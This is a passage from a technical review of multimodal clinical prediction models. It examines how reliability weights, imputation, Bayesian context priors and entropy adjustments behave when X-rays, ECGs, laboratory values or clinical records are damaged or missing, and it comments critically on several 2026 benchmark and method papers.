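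The laboratory weight fell by about 70%, as it should. The expert's variance also rose, so the effective precision fell by about 80%. If the weights are roughly normally distributed, a severely damaged set of laboratory values would have a lower weight than an undamaged set from another patient about 97% of the time. For mild damage the figure is only 66%, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

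However, the AUROC rose as the laboratory values got worse, so there was no drop in performance for the falling weight to prevent. The AUROC also rose, from 0.721 to 0.728, in the plain product of experts, which has no reliability weights.

Stable performance on damaged inputs is often ambiguous. *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment*, a 2026 paper on readmission to intensive care, reports that the AUROC fell only from 0.8258 to 0.8254 when 30% of sensor channels were lost at random. It attributes this stability to the diagnoses, text and other inputs, which can compensate for lost sensors. But the AUROC would also barely change if the model hardly used the sensors. Removing all the channels would help distinguish the two explanations.

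The model failed most clearly on the ECG. The weight it gave the ECG fell under mild and moderate noise, then rose to 0.513 under severe noise, higher than for a clean ECG. The ECG expert's variance also fell, so its effective precision nearly doubled, and the fusion formula treated the noisiest ECGs as the most reliable.

The full model nevertheless lost only 0.014 in AUROC under severe ECG noise, compared with 0.040 for DrFuse and 0.046 for Flex-MoE. The weights do not explain this advantage, since the plain product of experts lost only 0.009, and adding weights without the other training changes increased the drop to 0.030. The severely damaged ECG still helped, as the full model scored 0.745 with it and 0.728 without any ECG. The ideal weight for the ECG would therefore have fallen under noise but stayed above zero.

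On HAIM, damage to the tabular data and to the time series harmed performance most, but the weights on these inputs hardly changed. Between clean and severely damaged inputs, the weight fell from 0.951 to 0.944 for tabular data and rose from 0.915 to 0.922 for the time series. Across all modalities, the model's AUROC was 0.867 under mild damage and 0.842 under severe damage.

*Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) reports a larger loss. Adding noise with a standard deviation 30% of the signal's lowered mortality AUROC on MIMIC-IV from 0.923 to 0.825. The difference may be partly because Palo and colleagues damaged only one modality at a time, so the others could compensate.

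### Why a reliability weight is not a quality score

Training on outcomes cannot make the weight a measure of quality, because only the product of the weight and the precision affects the prediction. In the ECG results, moderate noise lowered the weight by 20%, but the variance also fell, so the effective precision fell by only 12%. Monitoring the weight alone would therefore have overestimated how much the model discounted the noisy input.

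The network was also not trained to recognise damage. Its training data contained no artificially damaged inputs, so it learned weights only for making good predictions from ordinary ones. Even undamaged laboratory values had a lower weight than undamaged X-rays, perhaps because they were less useful for this diagnosis. A low weight can therefore mean that an input is damaged, or that it is intact but uninformative. Noise can also raise the weight if it happens to produce confident-looking features, because the weight depends only on the expert's own mean and variance.

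In *When Does Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Matter?*, Moon, Pillai and Campbell (2026) propose a check on whether quality scores affect predictions. They freeze a trained model and shuffle the scores between test cases, so that a clean recording may receive the score of a noisy one. If the model relies on the scores, its performance should fall.

Moon and colleagues shuffled the quality scores given to a fusion rule, using sound, video and physiological recordings of people under stress. The scores came from direct measurements of problems such as clipped sound and blurred images. Shuffling them left balanced accuracy (the share of correct predictions for each outcome, averaged across outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5) practically unchanged, with differences between −0.002 and −0.011. Shuffling lowered balanced accuracy by 0.071 when the scores tracked artificial corruption, and by 0.346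 when they were built from the correct answers. The fusion rule could therefore use good scores, but the measured ones did not identify which input to trust.

Moon and colleagues argue that better choices were available, because always picking the best modality for each case would have raised balanced accuracy by more than 0.35. That figure exaggerates the possible gain, because picking the best modality every time requires knowing the true answer. Even if three classifiers guess at random, at least one will be right 88% of the time, and two of the three classifiers in the study scored below 0.5. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a signal's cleanliness can be unrelated to the correctness of its prediction than that the fusion rule missed a large gain.

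Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026) evaluated *BioSync*, a small model for wearable sensors, and found that its attention weights stayed nearly uniform and did not track sensor reliability. A variant with a separate quality gate did track reliability when it differed between people, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match). Learned weights can therefore reflect quality under some conditions, although much of the evaluation used simulated people.

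### Lost streams and gaps within them

*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares six fusion networks on nine datasets with more than 390,000 samples, including ECGs, heart sounds, sleep recordings, wearable sensor data and intensive-care records. Only the MIMIC-IV data, with about 5,100 patient episodes, include images. The networks receive these images as precomputed features, so the benchmark tests the fusion step and not the image network.

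It compares two kinds of loss. In one, a whole input stream disappears with a probability of 20% or 50%. In the other, every signal remains but has gaps that cover 20% or 50% of its length. Losing whole streams lowered the AUROC more than gaps did on seven of the nine datasets. The difference was large on MIMIC-IV, as these AUROCs show.

| Network | Nothing removed | Gaps, 50% | Lost streams, 50% | Share of performance above chance kept after stream loss |
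|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseMoE | 0.811 | 0.794 | 0.736 | 76% |
| Maestro | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.729 | 75% |
| CLIMB | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.708 | 74% |
| Flex-MoE | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.696 | 75% |
| MIRA | 0.741 | 0.744 | 0.681 | 75% |
| ShaSpec | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.615 | 74% |

The last column subtracts 0.5, the score of a random ranking, from each AUROC before comparing them. Gaps probably did less harm because they fell at different times in different signals, so when the heart rate was missing for an hour, the blood pressure was often still available.

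Zheng and colleagues applied the same kind and rate of data loss to the training, validation and test data. This imitates a hospital whose records have always been incomplete, but not a sensor that fails after the model goes into use, because the networks had already adapted to the losses. The fall in AUROC reflects both poorer training data and less information about each test patient.

The benchmark includes a study of imputation (filling gaps with estimates) on PTB-XL, a dataset of 12-lead ECGs. A diffusion model filled in the missing parts, and Zheng and colleagues trained three networks on the completed ECGs. Imputation raised the average AUROC by 0.001 to 0.038 for gaps within a lead, but for entirely missing leads it lowered the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.028 compared with filling them with zeros.

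The design of the imputation model explains much of this contrast. It reconstructed each lead without using the others. It could fill a gap using the same patient's heartbeat before and after, but for a missing lead it had nothing from that patient and could only produce a generic trace. The result shows that a realistic-looking substitute can be worse than an obvious blank, even for ranking. It doesn't show that reconstructions by DDL-CXR and GLR-MM are harmful, because both draw on the patient's other inputs.

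### Why mixture-of-experts networks rank differently

Zheng and colleagues found that their mixture-of-experts group (Flex-MoE, FuseMoE and Maestro) had the largest fall in AUROC in 16 of 18 comparisons where input streams were missing. But Flex-MoE was near the top in Palo and colleagues' experiments. The two teams scored, removed and trained on data differently, which explains at least part of the conflict.

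On MIMIC-IV, the only dataset with images, FuseMoE and Maestro had two of the largest falls in AUROC but kept the highest AUROCs, while ShaSpec had the smallest fall and the lowest AUROC. A hospital would prefer an AUROC of 0.736 after a larger fall to one of 0.615 after a smaller fall. A model that starts near chance has little performance to lose. All six models kept about three quarters of their performance above chance, so none was clearly more robust than the others.

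The difference remains in some cases after this calculation. On the PTB-XL ECGs with half the leads missing, ShaSpec kept 95% of its performance above chance, Flex-MoE 76% and FuseMoE 58%. But Maestro kept 91%, about the same as CLIMB, so the weakness did not extend to the whole group. The grouping is also debatable, because MIRA also contains a mixture of experts but is grouped in the benchmark with channel-independent networks, which process each signal separately.

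The number of input streams probably matters more than the model family. Twelve ECG leads can be present in 4,095 combinations. PTB-XL has about 21,800 recordings, so with half the leads missing at random there are only about five recordings per combination, and about five with every lead present. This gives Flex-MoE little to learn from, because its experts train first on complete examples and then specialise by combination. In the benchmark, MIMIC-IV has four streams and therefore only 15 combinations, as does HAIM. Flex-MoE's performance on MIMIC-IV fell by 0.064, less than the fall of 0.074 for CLIMB.

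The two comparisons also trained their models differently. MuteBench trained every network with the same input losses. Palo and colleagues kept each method's usual training, so Flex-MoE learned from incomplete inputs while early fusion and their HAIM version of DrFuse did not. With inputs missing, Flex-MoE scored 0.783, and early fusion and DrFuse both scored about 0.753. Some of Flex-MoE's lead may come from its training rather than its routing, given how much training on incomplete inputs helped in the ablation.

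Flex-MoE did worse than ShaSpec and CLIMB in two further MuteBench checks on ECGs and wearable sensors. In the first, Zheng and colleagues compared networks of similar size on two datasets with half the data removed. The average AUROC was 0.803 for ShaSpec, 0.737 for CLIMB and 0.699 for Flex-MoE. In the second, they transferred networks from PTB-XL to ECGs from another source and removed leads only at test time, which is closer to an unexpected failure. Flex-MoE's score fell from 0.729 to 0.658, CLIMB's from 0.832 to 0.799 and ShaSpec's from 0.766 to 0.753. These ECG results are weak evidence for or against Flex-MoE in a model that uses an X-ray and a time-series record, where only three combinations of available inputs are possible.

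### Missing values in longitudinal cancer data

Even when a clinical record is present, it may lack its most important entry. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Mendes, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 1,365 patients with lung cancer, 618 with kidney cancer and 274 with gastric cancer. The lung and kidney data include microscope slides, scans and gene activity, but the gastric data contain no images.

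One test hid the tumour-stage variables, which are among the strongest predictors of survival. The table gives balanced accuracy for a Transformer that represents each modality as a single token.

| Cohort | Inputs | Stage known | Stage hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | clinical record | 69.5% | 50.6% |
| | record, images and genes | 71.7% | 57.4% |
| Kidney | clinical record | 80.9% | 59.9% |
| | record, images and genes | 78.7% | 69.9% |

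For kidney cancer, adding images and gene data slightly lowered accuracy when the stage was known, but raised it by ten percentage points when the stage was hidden. A comparison using only complete records would have made the added data seem useless and hidden their value as a backup for missing inputs.

Mendes and colleagues then gave each clinical variable its own token, which let them compare two ways of handling a missing value. Masking stops the network from attending to the token, while the alternative fills it with a placeholder value. With the gaps that occurred naturally in the data, masking was better for kidney cancer with all modalities (81.2% against 75.2%), but the placeholder was better for lung cancer with the clinical record alone (66.0% against 61.6%). A placeholder lets the network learn from the fact that a test is missing, which can be a sign of how ill the patient is.

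With the tumour stage hidden and all modalities in use, masking reached 65.9% for lung cancer and the placeholder reached 62.7%. For kidney cancer, masking reached 67.0% and the placeholder 67.8%, a difference well within the variation between test groups. When the team removed kidney patients' clinical variables at random, masking did better than the placeholder at every level of missingness.

They conclude that one token per variable is more robust than one per modality. The lung results support this, since one token per variable scored 65.9% and one per modality scored 57.4% when the stage was hidden. However, the kidney results don't support it, because the single-token version scored 69.9%, higher than both of the others.

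A placeholder for missing data can make a model's attention misleading as an explanation. For one lung patient whose tumour stage was missing, the placeholder model gave high attention to the placeholder token, while the masked model relied more on the microscope slides. Both models' predictions were correct.

For lung and gastric cancer, Mendes and colleagues also added later treatments and follow-up visits. They compared an encoding learned from the elapsed time with the standard one based on position in the sequence. The results were similar, which suggests that giving a network the exact timing of its inputs does not guarantee better predictions. When predicting survival from the full sequence, the learned encoding scored 73.4% for lung cancer and the standard one 75.2%. For gastric cancer, the scores were 71.5% and 70.4%.

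The study is one of the few here that compares a model's probabilities with a simple baseline, a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates survival for a group and gives every member the same probability. For high-risk lung patients one year after diagnosis, the curve had a Brier score of 0.039 and the Transformer 0.225, where lower is better. The Transformer's first-year probabilities would therefore have been a poor basis for deciding which patients to refer to a clinician, but from the second year on it had the lower score.

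### Artificial faults and real ones

Random removal can make missing data look easier to handle than they are. *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness* (Giesa, Zhumagambetov and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 ways of filling gaps in vital signs from two intensive-care databases and one surgical dataset. The researchers removed values at random, as most earlier studies had, and also in patterns learned from the real gaps.

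Systolic and diastolic pressure come from the same device, so in the real data they were always missing together. Random removal often deletes only one, and a network can estimate it from the other. In the MIMIC data, the error in reconstructed systolic pressure was 0.6% with random gaps and 9.9% with realistic ones. With random gaps, deep networks clearly beat linear interpolation (a straight line between the neighbouring measurements), but with realistic gaps, interpolation had the lowest error on all three datasets among methods that can use later measurements. A bedside model has no later measurements, so it can't interpolate, and Giesa and colleagues consider carrying the last value forward a reasonable choice for live predictions.

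*Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care* (Poette, Mouysset and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in 26,167 stays from MIMIC-IV. About 16% of the real gaps affected all four vital signs at once, as happens when staff move a patient for a scan. Random gaps gave lower errors than most of the realistic ones, but a Transformer slightly outperformed linear interpolation in most scenarios. The best method differed between the two studies, but random removal gave overly optimistic results in both.

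Average errors can also hide larger errors in the patients for whom accuracy matters most. The typical error in mean blood pressure was about 10 mmHg, but it rose to 15–17 mmHg when the true pressure was below 65 or above 100 mmHg. Only about 5% of the removed values lay in those ranges, so a test that removes values at random provides little information about the error to expect when the monitor fails on a patient in shock.

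The same concern applies to the missing X-rays in HAIM. Every observation had an X-ray before the researchers removed it, so the tests leave out patients whose doctors saw no need for one.

Some evidence from outside medicine supports using artificial damage as a substitute for real damage. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared models that label the parts of an image and found that their accuracy under artificial corruption correlated with their accuracy under real bad conditions, at 0.69 to 0.86 depending on the measure. This suggests that a model that copes well with artificial damage will tend to cope well with similar real damage. It doesn't show how much accuracy the model will lose under real damage, or whether its uncertainty will rise.

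Many hospital faults also look little like noise. A sharp X-ray can belong to the wrong patient, or show a patient rotated so that the heart looks larger than it is. The HAIM test deletes half of the features extracted from an otherwise intact image, which no scanner fault does. Faults can also occur together, but Palo and colleagues damaged only one modality at a time. Zheng and colleagues list failures with a shared source as an open problem.

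The laboratory test on Symile, where the reliability weight worked best, used an extremely implausible fault. Fifty independent random numbers do not resemble any real patient's blood results, so a network may detect them as abnormal without having learned anything about laboratory errors. If a nurse mislabels a tube, the results are real and consistent with one another but wrong for this patient. Researchers could simulate this error by swapping laboratory results between patients. An expert that receives only the laboratory values could not detect the swap, and its reliability weight, which depends on that expert alone, should stay about the same.

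## Training models to be uncertain about corrupted or mismatched inputs

In the stress tests by Palo and colleagues, the network that set the reliability weights had never trained on damaged inputs, and it gave the noisiest ECGs the most weight. A more direct approach is to damage some inputs deliberately, add them to the training data, and penalise the network for making confident predictions from them. Lechuga López and colleagues do this in MedCertAIn, their 2026 method for predicting death in hospital from a chest X-ray and a time-series record. They apply the same penalty to undamaged pairs in which the X-ray and the record don't seem to match. They use the version of MedFuse that places the two feature lists side by side, and change only how it is trained.

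### Bayesian networks and their priors

A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each of its weights, the numbers that turn inputs into a prediction, whereas an ordinary network learns a single value for each. To make a prediction, the software draws several sets of weights, calculates the risk with each set and averages the results. If three sets give a patient risks of 5%, 20% and 65%, the average is 30% and its entropy is 0.61. If all three give 5%, the entropy is 0.20. Uncertainty about the weights can therefore raise the entropy of a prediction, which cannot happen in an ordinary network because it has only one set of weights.

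The prior is the distribution over the weights before the network has seen any outcomes, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a network of this size, so variational inference approximates it with a simpler distribution, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible. MedCertAIn gives each weight an independent normal distribution with a learned mean and variance, which doubles the number of values to learn.

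The usual prior is also a bell curve for each weight, centred on zero. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) note in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* that this only weakly constrains the network's predictions for inputs unlike its training data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds that a classical Bayesian neural network's uncertainty comes only from doubt about its parameters, although an input value never seen in training should raise it too. This matters in medicine because clinical models become less reliable on such inputs, as Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues note in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*.

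*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) proposes priors that allow more uncertainty far from the training inputs and less close to them. Designers rarely have examples of the unusual inputs a model will receive later, so Hafner and colleagues made their own by adding noise to the training inputs, then trained the network to give a wide range of answers for them. Later work calls such examples context points. According to *FSP-Laplace* (2024), these points should cover the inputs a model may plausibly receive in use, which is a useful standard for judging artificial faults in medical data.

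### A cost for confident predictions

MedCertAIn's training maximises an objective with three parts:

$$\mathcal F=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[\log p(y\mid x,\theta)]}_{\text{fit to outcomes}}-\underbrace{\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{distance from prior}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[c(x_c,\theta)]}_{\text{context cost}} .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $q$ for their learned distribution and $p$ for the basic prior. The first part rewards the network for giving high probability to what actually happened to the training patients. The second keeps the weights near the prior, which is centred on zero for the final layer and on the values of an already trained network for the layers before it. The third applies only to the context pairs $x_c$, and the appendix defines it, for a model with one output, as

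$$c=\tau\, f^{\top}C^{-1}f,\qquad C=s_1hh^{\top}+s_2I .$$

The vector $f$ holds the predicted log-odds of death for a batch of context pairs. The penalty is zero if these log-odds are all 0, which means a predicted risk of 50% for every pair, where entropy is highest. The matrix $h$ holds the features that the already trained network extracts from each pair, and $\tau$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are settings.

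With a single context pair and the illustrative values $C = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, predicting log-odds of +2 (a risk of 88%) gives a penalty of 2² / 2 = 2, as does predicting −2 (a risk of 12%). For two pairs, the penalty also depends on how similar their features are. If the features are identical and $C$ has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, predicting +2 for both gives a penalty of 2.7, while predicting +2 for one and −2 for the other gives 8. If the features had nothing in common, both combinations would give 4. The matrix therefore makes the penalty largest for confident, contradictory predictions on similar inputs.

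With a blank image and a blank record, the best estimate of a patient's risk of death is the average rate, which was about 15% for patients with both modalities in the original MedFuse test set. That estimate has an entropy of 0.42 nats. The context cost pulls the prediction higher, towards 50%, where entropy is greatest. This may be acceptable when a clinician reviews every uncertain case, but a ward that displayed the predicted risk would overstate it for many of these patients.

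### Choosing the context pairs

The context set contains 5,347 pairs made from the 4,485 training pairs. The first 4,485 are damaged copies of the training pairs. The possible changes to the time-series record are deleting its start, adding random noise and reversing the order of time. The X-ray has seven possible changes: a random crop, a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, blurring, inversion of light and dark, solarisation (inversion of only the brightest parts) and changes in brightness and contrast.

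The listed changes only partly meet the standard in *FSP-Laplace*. Blurring and cropping resemble real faults, but solarising an image or reversing a patient's time series does not. Some of the changes also leave most of the information intact. For example, a stable patient's record looks much the same in reverse, so the network is trained to predict the true outcome from the original while the context term in the loss pulls its prediction for an almost identical copy towards 50%. Lechuga López and colleagues took the changes from earlier work on other tasks and call for versions based on real clinical faults.

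The other 862 context pairs are undamaged. To find them, the team first trained a separate pair of networks, one for images and one for records, using ConVIRT, a method originally designed to match medical images with their written reports. Here the networks learn to give similar features to an X-ray and a record from the same patient, and less similar features to those from different patients. The method compares features by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

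A training pair enters the context set if its similarity $s$ is well below average:

$$s<\bar s-v\,\sigma_s ,$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean over the training pairs, $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation and $v$ lies between 1 and 2. Suppose the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.15. With $v=1$ the threshold is 0.45, so a pair with a similarity of 0.35 enters the set. With $v=2$ the threshold falls to 0.30 and the same pair stays out. (The paper sometimes calls the quantity a cosine distance, but selecting low distances would pick the best-matched pairs.) The 862 selected pairs are 19% of the training set. On a bell curve, 16% of pairs lie below the threshold at $v=1$ and 2% at $v=2$, so the team probably used a value near 1.

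The training set still has all 4,485 pairs, so training uses these 862 patients twice, once with their true outcomes and once with a penalty that pushes their predictions towards 50%. Suppose 10% of such patients die. If the penalty were $f^2/20$ and each patient counted equally in both roles, the combined loss would be lowest at a predicted risk of 22%, more than double the actual rate, even though these are real patients with undamaged data.

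Lechuga López and colleagues describe the selection as label-free because nobody has to mark which pairs are uncertain, which is practical in a hospital, where such labels don't exist. Labels may still have influenced the selection, because the team chose the version of ConVIRT with the highest validation AUROC, a score normally calculated using labels.

### Results on 1,242 patients

The test set included 1,242 patients with both inputs. The task was to predict death in hospital after the first 48 hours of intensive care. The scores are averages over five training runs.

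| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | AUPRC | Selective AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeTra | 0.783 | 0.724 | 0.411 | 0.296 |
| DrFuse | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.472 | 0.437 |
| MedFuse | 0.819 | 0.659 | 0.466 | 0.203 |
| Bayesian MedFuse, uninformative prior | 0.820 | 0.711 | 0.485 | 0.357 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.835 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.599 |

An uninformative prior is the usual normal distribution without context pairs. MedCertAIn is the only model in the table whose selective AUROC is higher than its ordinary AUROC. For the other models, referring uncertain patients left a group that the model ranked less accurately on average.

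MedCertAIn's selective AUROC is 0.198 higher than MedFuse's but only 0.072 higher than DrFuse's, so the comparison with MedFuse makes the gain look unusually large. Selective scores also depend on the general level of the predicted risks, as halving the risks of the ten invented patients showed, and the context penalty can change that level. MedCertAIn and MedFuse differ by 0.016 in ordinary AUROC, and the standard errors of about 0.001 cover only the variation between training runs.

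MedCertAIn also received extra training, because it started from the five best trained versions of MedFuse. The Bayesian version with an uninformative prior had the same extra training but reached only 0.711, so extra training alone does not explain the result.

Most of the improvement appeared even without the X-ray. The next table compares MedFuse with a version of MedCertAIn that used only corrupted context pairs.

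| Inputs | AUROC, MedFuse | AUROC, MedCertAIn | Selective AUROC, MedFuse | Selective AUROC, MedCertAIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.615 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.567 |
| Record | 0.760 | 0.825 | 0.670 | 0.807 |
| Both | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.659 | 0.841 |

The new training raised the selective AUROC by 0.137 with the record alone, about three quarters of the 0.182 gain with both inputs. A model with one input has no conflict between modalities to resolve, so most of this benefit must come from something other than better handling of disagreement. The training did not help with the X-ray alone. The record-only baseline may also have been weak, since a record-only network in the original MedFuse study reached an AUROC of 0.825 on patients with both inputs, the same score that MedCertAIn reached here with the record alone.

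The benefit also depended on age. Among patients over 60, MedCertAIn's selective AUROC was higher than its ordinary AUROC (0.863 versus 0.832). It was lower among those aged 18–45 (0.723 versus 0.824) and 45–60 (0.730 versus 0.811), so in patients under 60, referring uncertain cases made the average ranking worse than using the model for everyone. MedCertAIn still beat MedFuse's selective AUROC in every age group, as Lechuga López and colleagues stress.

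### Simpler ways to estimate uncertainty

The appendix compares MedCertAIn with three common methods on later outcomes. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout averages repeated predictions from one network, with random parts switched off each time. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by one number, chosen on validation data, to make predictions more or less extreme. The table gives selective AUROCs for predicting death over longer horizons.

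| Horizon | MedFuse | Deep ensemble | MC dropout | Uninformative prior | MedCertAIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.582 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.581 | 0.683 |
| 6 months | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.556 | 0.563 | 0.683 |
| 1 year | 0.545 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.537 | 0.661 |

Temperature scaling leaves MedFuse's selective scores unchanged, because dividing all log-odds by the same positive number changes neither the order of the risks nor the order of their entropies. For the same reason, it cannot change MedFuse's 0.659 on the 48-hour task.

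The ensemble barely differed from a single MedFuse network. Networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistakes, and averaging the networks does not remove those mistakes. MedCertAIn's advantage of about 0.1 is much larger than any difference among the other methods. However, the selective AUROCs for MC dropout and MedCertAIn are identical at three and six months, including their standard errors, so one of the rows may contain a copying error.

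At these horizons, MedCertAIn's advantage was almost entirely in selective prediction. Its ordinary AUROC was at most 0.012 above MedFuse's, and its AUPRC was slightly lower at six months (0.189 versus 0.196) and at one year (0.222 versus 0.227).

### What corruption and low similarity each contribute

Lechuga López and colleagues trained versions with different context sets, again for death in hospital after 48 hours.

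| Context pairs | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Standard error of selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uninformative prior) | 0.820 | 0.711 | 0.034 |
| Low similarity | 0.821 | 0.749 | 0.013 |
| Hardest 20% of training pairs | 0.821 | 0.790 | 0.011 |
| Corrupted | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.006 |
| Corrupted and low similarity | 0.835 | 0.857 | 0.005 |

Corruption accounts for most of the gain, raising the selective AUROC by 0.130. Adding the low-similarity pairs raised it by a further 0.016, about twice the standard error, so this effect is probable but small. Low similarity alone improved on the uninformative prior by 0.038, about one standard error of that difference.

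The same kinds of corruption had much less effect in an earlier version of the method, called M2D2 (multimodal data-driven). Lechuga Lopez, Rudner and Shamout (2023), in *Informative Priors Improve the Reliability of Multimodal Clinical Data Classification*, used it to recognise 25 diagnoses in 2,161 test samples with both an X-ray and a record. The ordinary network had a selective AUROC of 0.724. The Bayesian network reached 0.748 with either a standard prior or M2D2, so the corrupted context pairs added nothing on this measure. They raised the ordinary AUROC slightly, from 0.729 to 0.735. M2D2's 0.748 was the best result from four context batch sizes, which scored between 0.728 and 0.748 on the test set.

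The later study predicted a different outcome and changed the formula for the context cost and the tuning procedure. Any of these changes could explain why corruption became much more effective. Results also varied widely between diagnoses in the 2023 study. For the ordinary network, referral lowered the average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.595 for acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke, which affected 8% of the patients. It raised the average from 0.755 to 0.855 for chronic kidney disease, which affected 24%. A large gain in predicting death may therefore not carry over to another outcome.

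### Does low similarity mean disagreement?

MedCertAIn's selection rule assumes that a prediction is more uncertain when the features of the two modalities don't match. But cosine similarity measures how well the networks could match a patient's X-ray with her own record, not whether the two imply the same outcome. Similarity can be low when the modalities agree about the outcome and high when they disagree.

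An X-ray and a record may have low similarity even if each suggests a 10% risk of death, for example when the X-ray shows an unusual metal implant that has left no trace in the patient's vital signs. They can also have high similarity when they indicate different risks. A patient with sepsis may have clear lungs on the X-ray and falling blood pressure in the record, and if that combination is common in the training data, ConVIRT can learn to give the two a high similarity.

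The team also tested a second version of the rule, which averages the similarity between the modalities with how close the patient's X-ray is to the average X-ray and how close the record is to the average record. This version selects patients partly because they are unusual, whether or not their modalities match. Its selective AUROC was 0.755 without corrupted pairs and 0.848 with them, compared with 0.749 and 0.857 for the original rule. If the original rule specifically captured disagreement between the modalities, adding a measure of unusualness should have made the results clearly worse. The results fit the simpler explanation that both rules mostly pick unusual patients.

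A second context set contained the hardest 20% of training pairs, those with the largest prediction errors. These pairs, about 897 in total, gave a selective AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.749 for the 862 low-similarity pairs. The model's errors were therefore a better guide to where it should be uncertain than the match between modalities, although finding them requires known outcomes. Ordinary fine-tuning of MedFuse on the hard pairs lowered its AUROC to 0.233, which is far below chance and means that the network had largely reversed its ranking of patients.

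Neither comparison tests this directly. A direct test could train a separate mortality model for each modality and check whether their predictions differ more in pairs with low similarity. Another could fill the context set with 862 randomly chosen training pairs. If these also raised the selective AUROC from 0.841 to about 0.857, the gain would come from pulling predictions for real patients towards 50%, not from similarity.

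Low similarity may be better suited to detecting an X-ray filed under the wrong name, because ConVIRT learns to tell a patient's own X-ray from those of other patients. A network that receives only the image cannot detect this error. MedCertAIn calculates similarity only to choose its context pairs and reports only entropy for a new patient, so a hospital that wanted warnings about misfiled X-rays would have to run the ConVIRT networks separately.

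### Calibration and damaged inputs

Lechuga López and colleagues say that MedCertAIn is designed to produce calibrated predictions, but their appendix shows no improvement in expected calibration error (ECE). On the 48-hour task, ECE was 4.3 percentage points for MedCertAIn, 3.2 for MedFuse, and 3.5 to 3.6 for the ensemble, temperature scaling and MC dropout. MedCertAIn also had a higher ECE than MedFuse at all three longer horizons, and the researchers acknowledge the trade-off in the appendix. MedCertAIn's Brier score was slightly better than MedFuse's at 48 hours (0.100 against 0.102) and worse at three months (0.076 against 0.068).

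One would expect a higher ECE from a method that pulls some predictions towards 50% when most patients survive. But ECE does not show the direction of the errors, so it cannot confirm that MedCertAIn's predicted risks are too high. A hospital could still use the entropies to decide which patients to refer and recalibrate the risks separately.

A larger gap is that the paper reports no tests on damaged inputs, even in the appendices. All training and test patients had both an X-ray and a record, and the test inputs were unaltered. The results show that penalising confidence on damaged pairs helped the model sort ordinary patients. Lechuga López and colleagues did not measure whether the model's entropy rises when an X-ray is blurred or a record is noisy, which is what the context cost is meant to achieve.

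Such a test would be easy to run by damaging the 1,242 test pairs and comparing each patient's entropy before and after. It would be most informative with faults the model had not seen in training, and with one modality damaged at a time. MedCertAIn's corrupted pairs alter both modalities, so a network could learn to be uncertain only when both inputs look abnormal and remain confident when a ruined X-ray accompanies a clean record, which is probably more common in hospitals.

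The training does not cover missing modalities either, and no context pair contains an outdated X-ray with an otherwise normal record. Such pairs would be easy to create for patients with several X-rays, because the MIMIC databases include time stamps. All the data came from one hospital system in Boston, which Lechuga López and colleagues list as a limitation. They list missing modalities as future work.

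### Raising uncertainty when an important input is missing

When a whole modality is absent, the software knows it, so a designer can raise the uncertainty directly without retraining the model. Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer’s disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, do this in NITROGEN, a Transformer that distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. Its inputs are brain measurements from MRI scans, in the form of a table, together with age, sex, education, a genetic risk factor and protein levels in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. It uses no time series. The network ignores missing values, and a formula then increases the entropy of the prediction:

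$$H_{\text{adj}}=H\Bigl(1+\beta\sum_{k\in\text{missing}}I_k\Bigr).$$

Here $I_k$ is modality $k$'s share of the total importance. To estimate it, the team shuffles each feature between patients, measures how much prediction quality changes, and averages the change over the modality's features. The setting $\beta$ determines how strongly missing data count.

Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues tested the formula on 882 validation cases with $\beta=0.4$ and referred cases with an entropy above 0.9 to a clinician. Entropy runs from 0 to 1 on their scale, so without the adjustment this threshold refers cases with a predicted probability between about 32% and 68%. The fluid measurements were missing in 70% of the whole dataset, and other inputs were nearly complete. The adjustment raised the average entropy by 4%, from 0.428 to 0.446, which implies a multiplier of roughly 1.06 for a person without fluid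 measurements. Someone with a predicted probability of 30% has an entropy of 0.88 and is not referred if all inputs are present. Without the fluid measurements, the adjusted entropy is about 0.93 and the case is referred.

| Referral rule | Cases retained | Accuracy on retained cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 882 | 86.2% |
| Plain entropy | 774 | 89.3% |
| Adjusted entropy | 756 | 90.0% |

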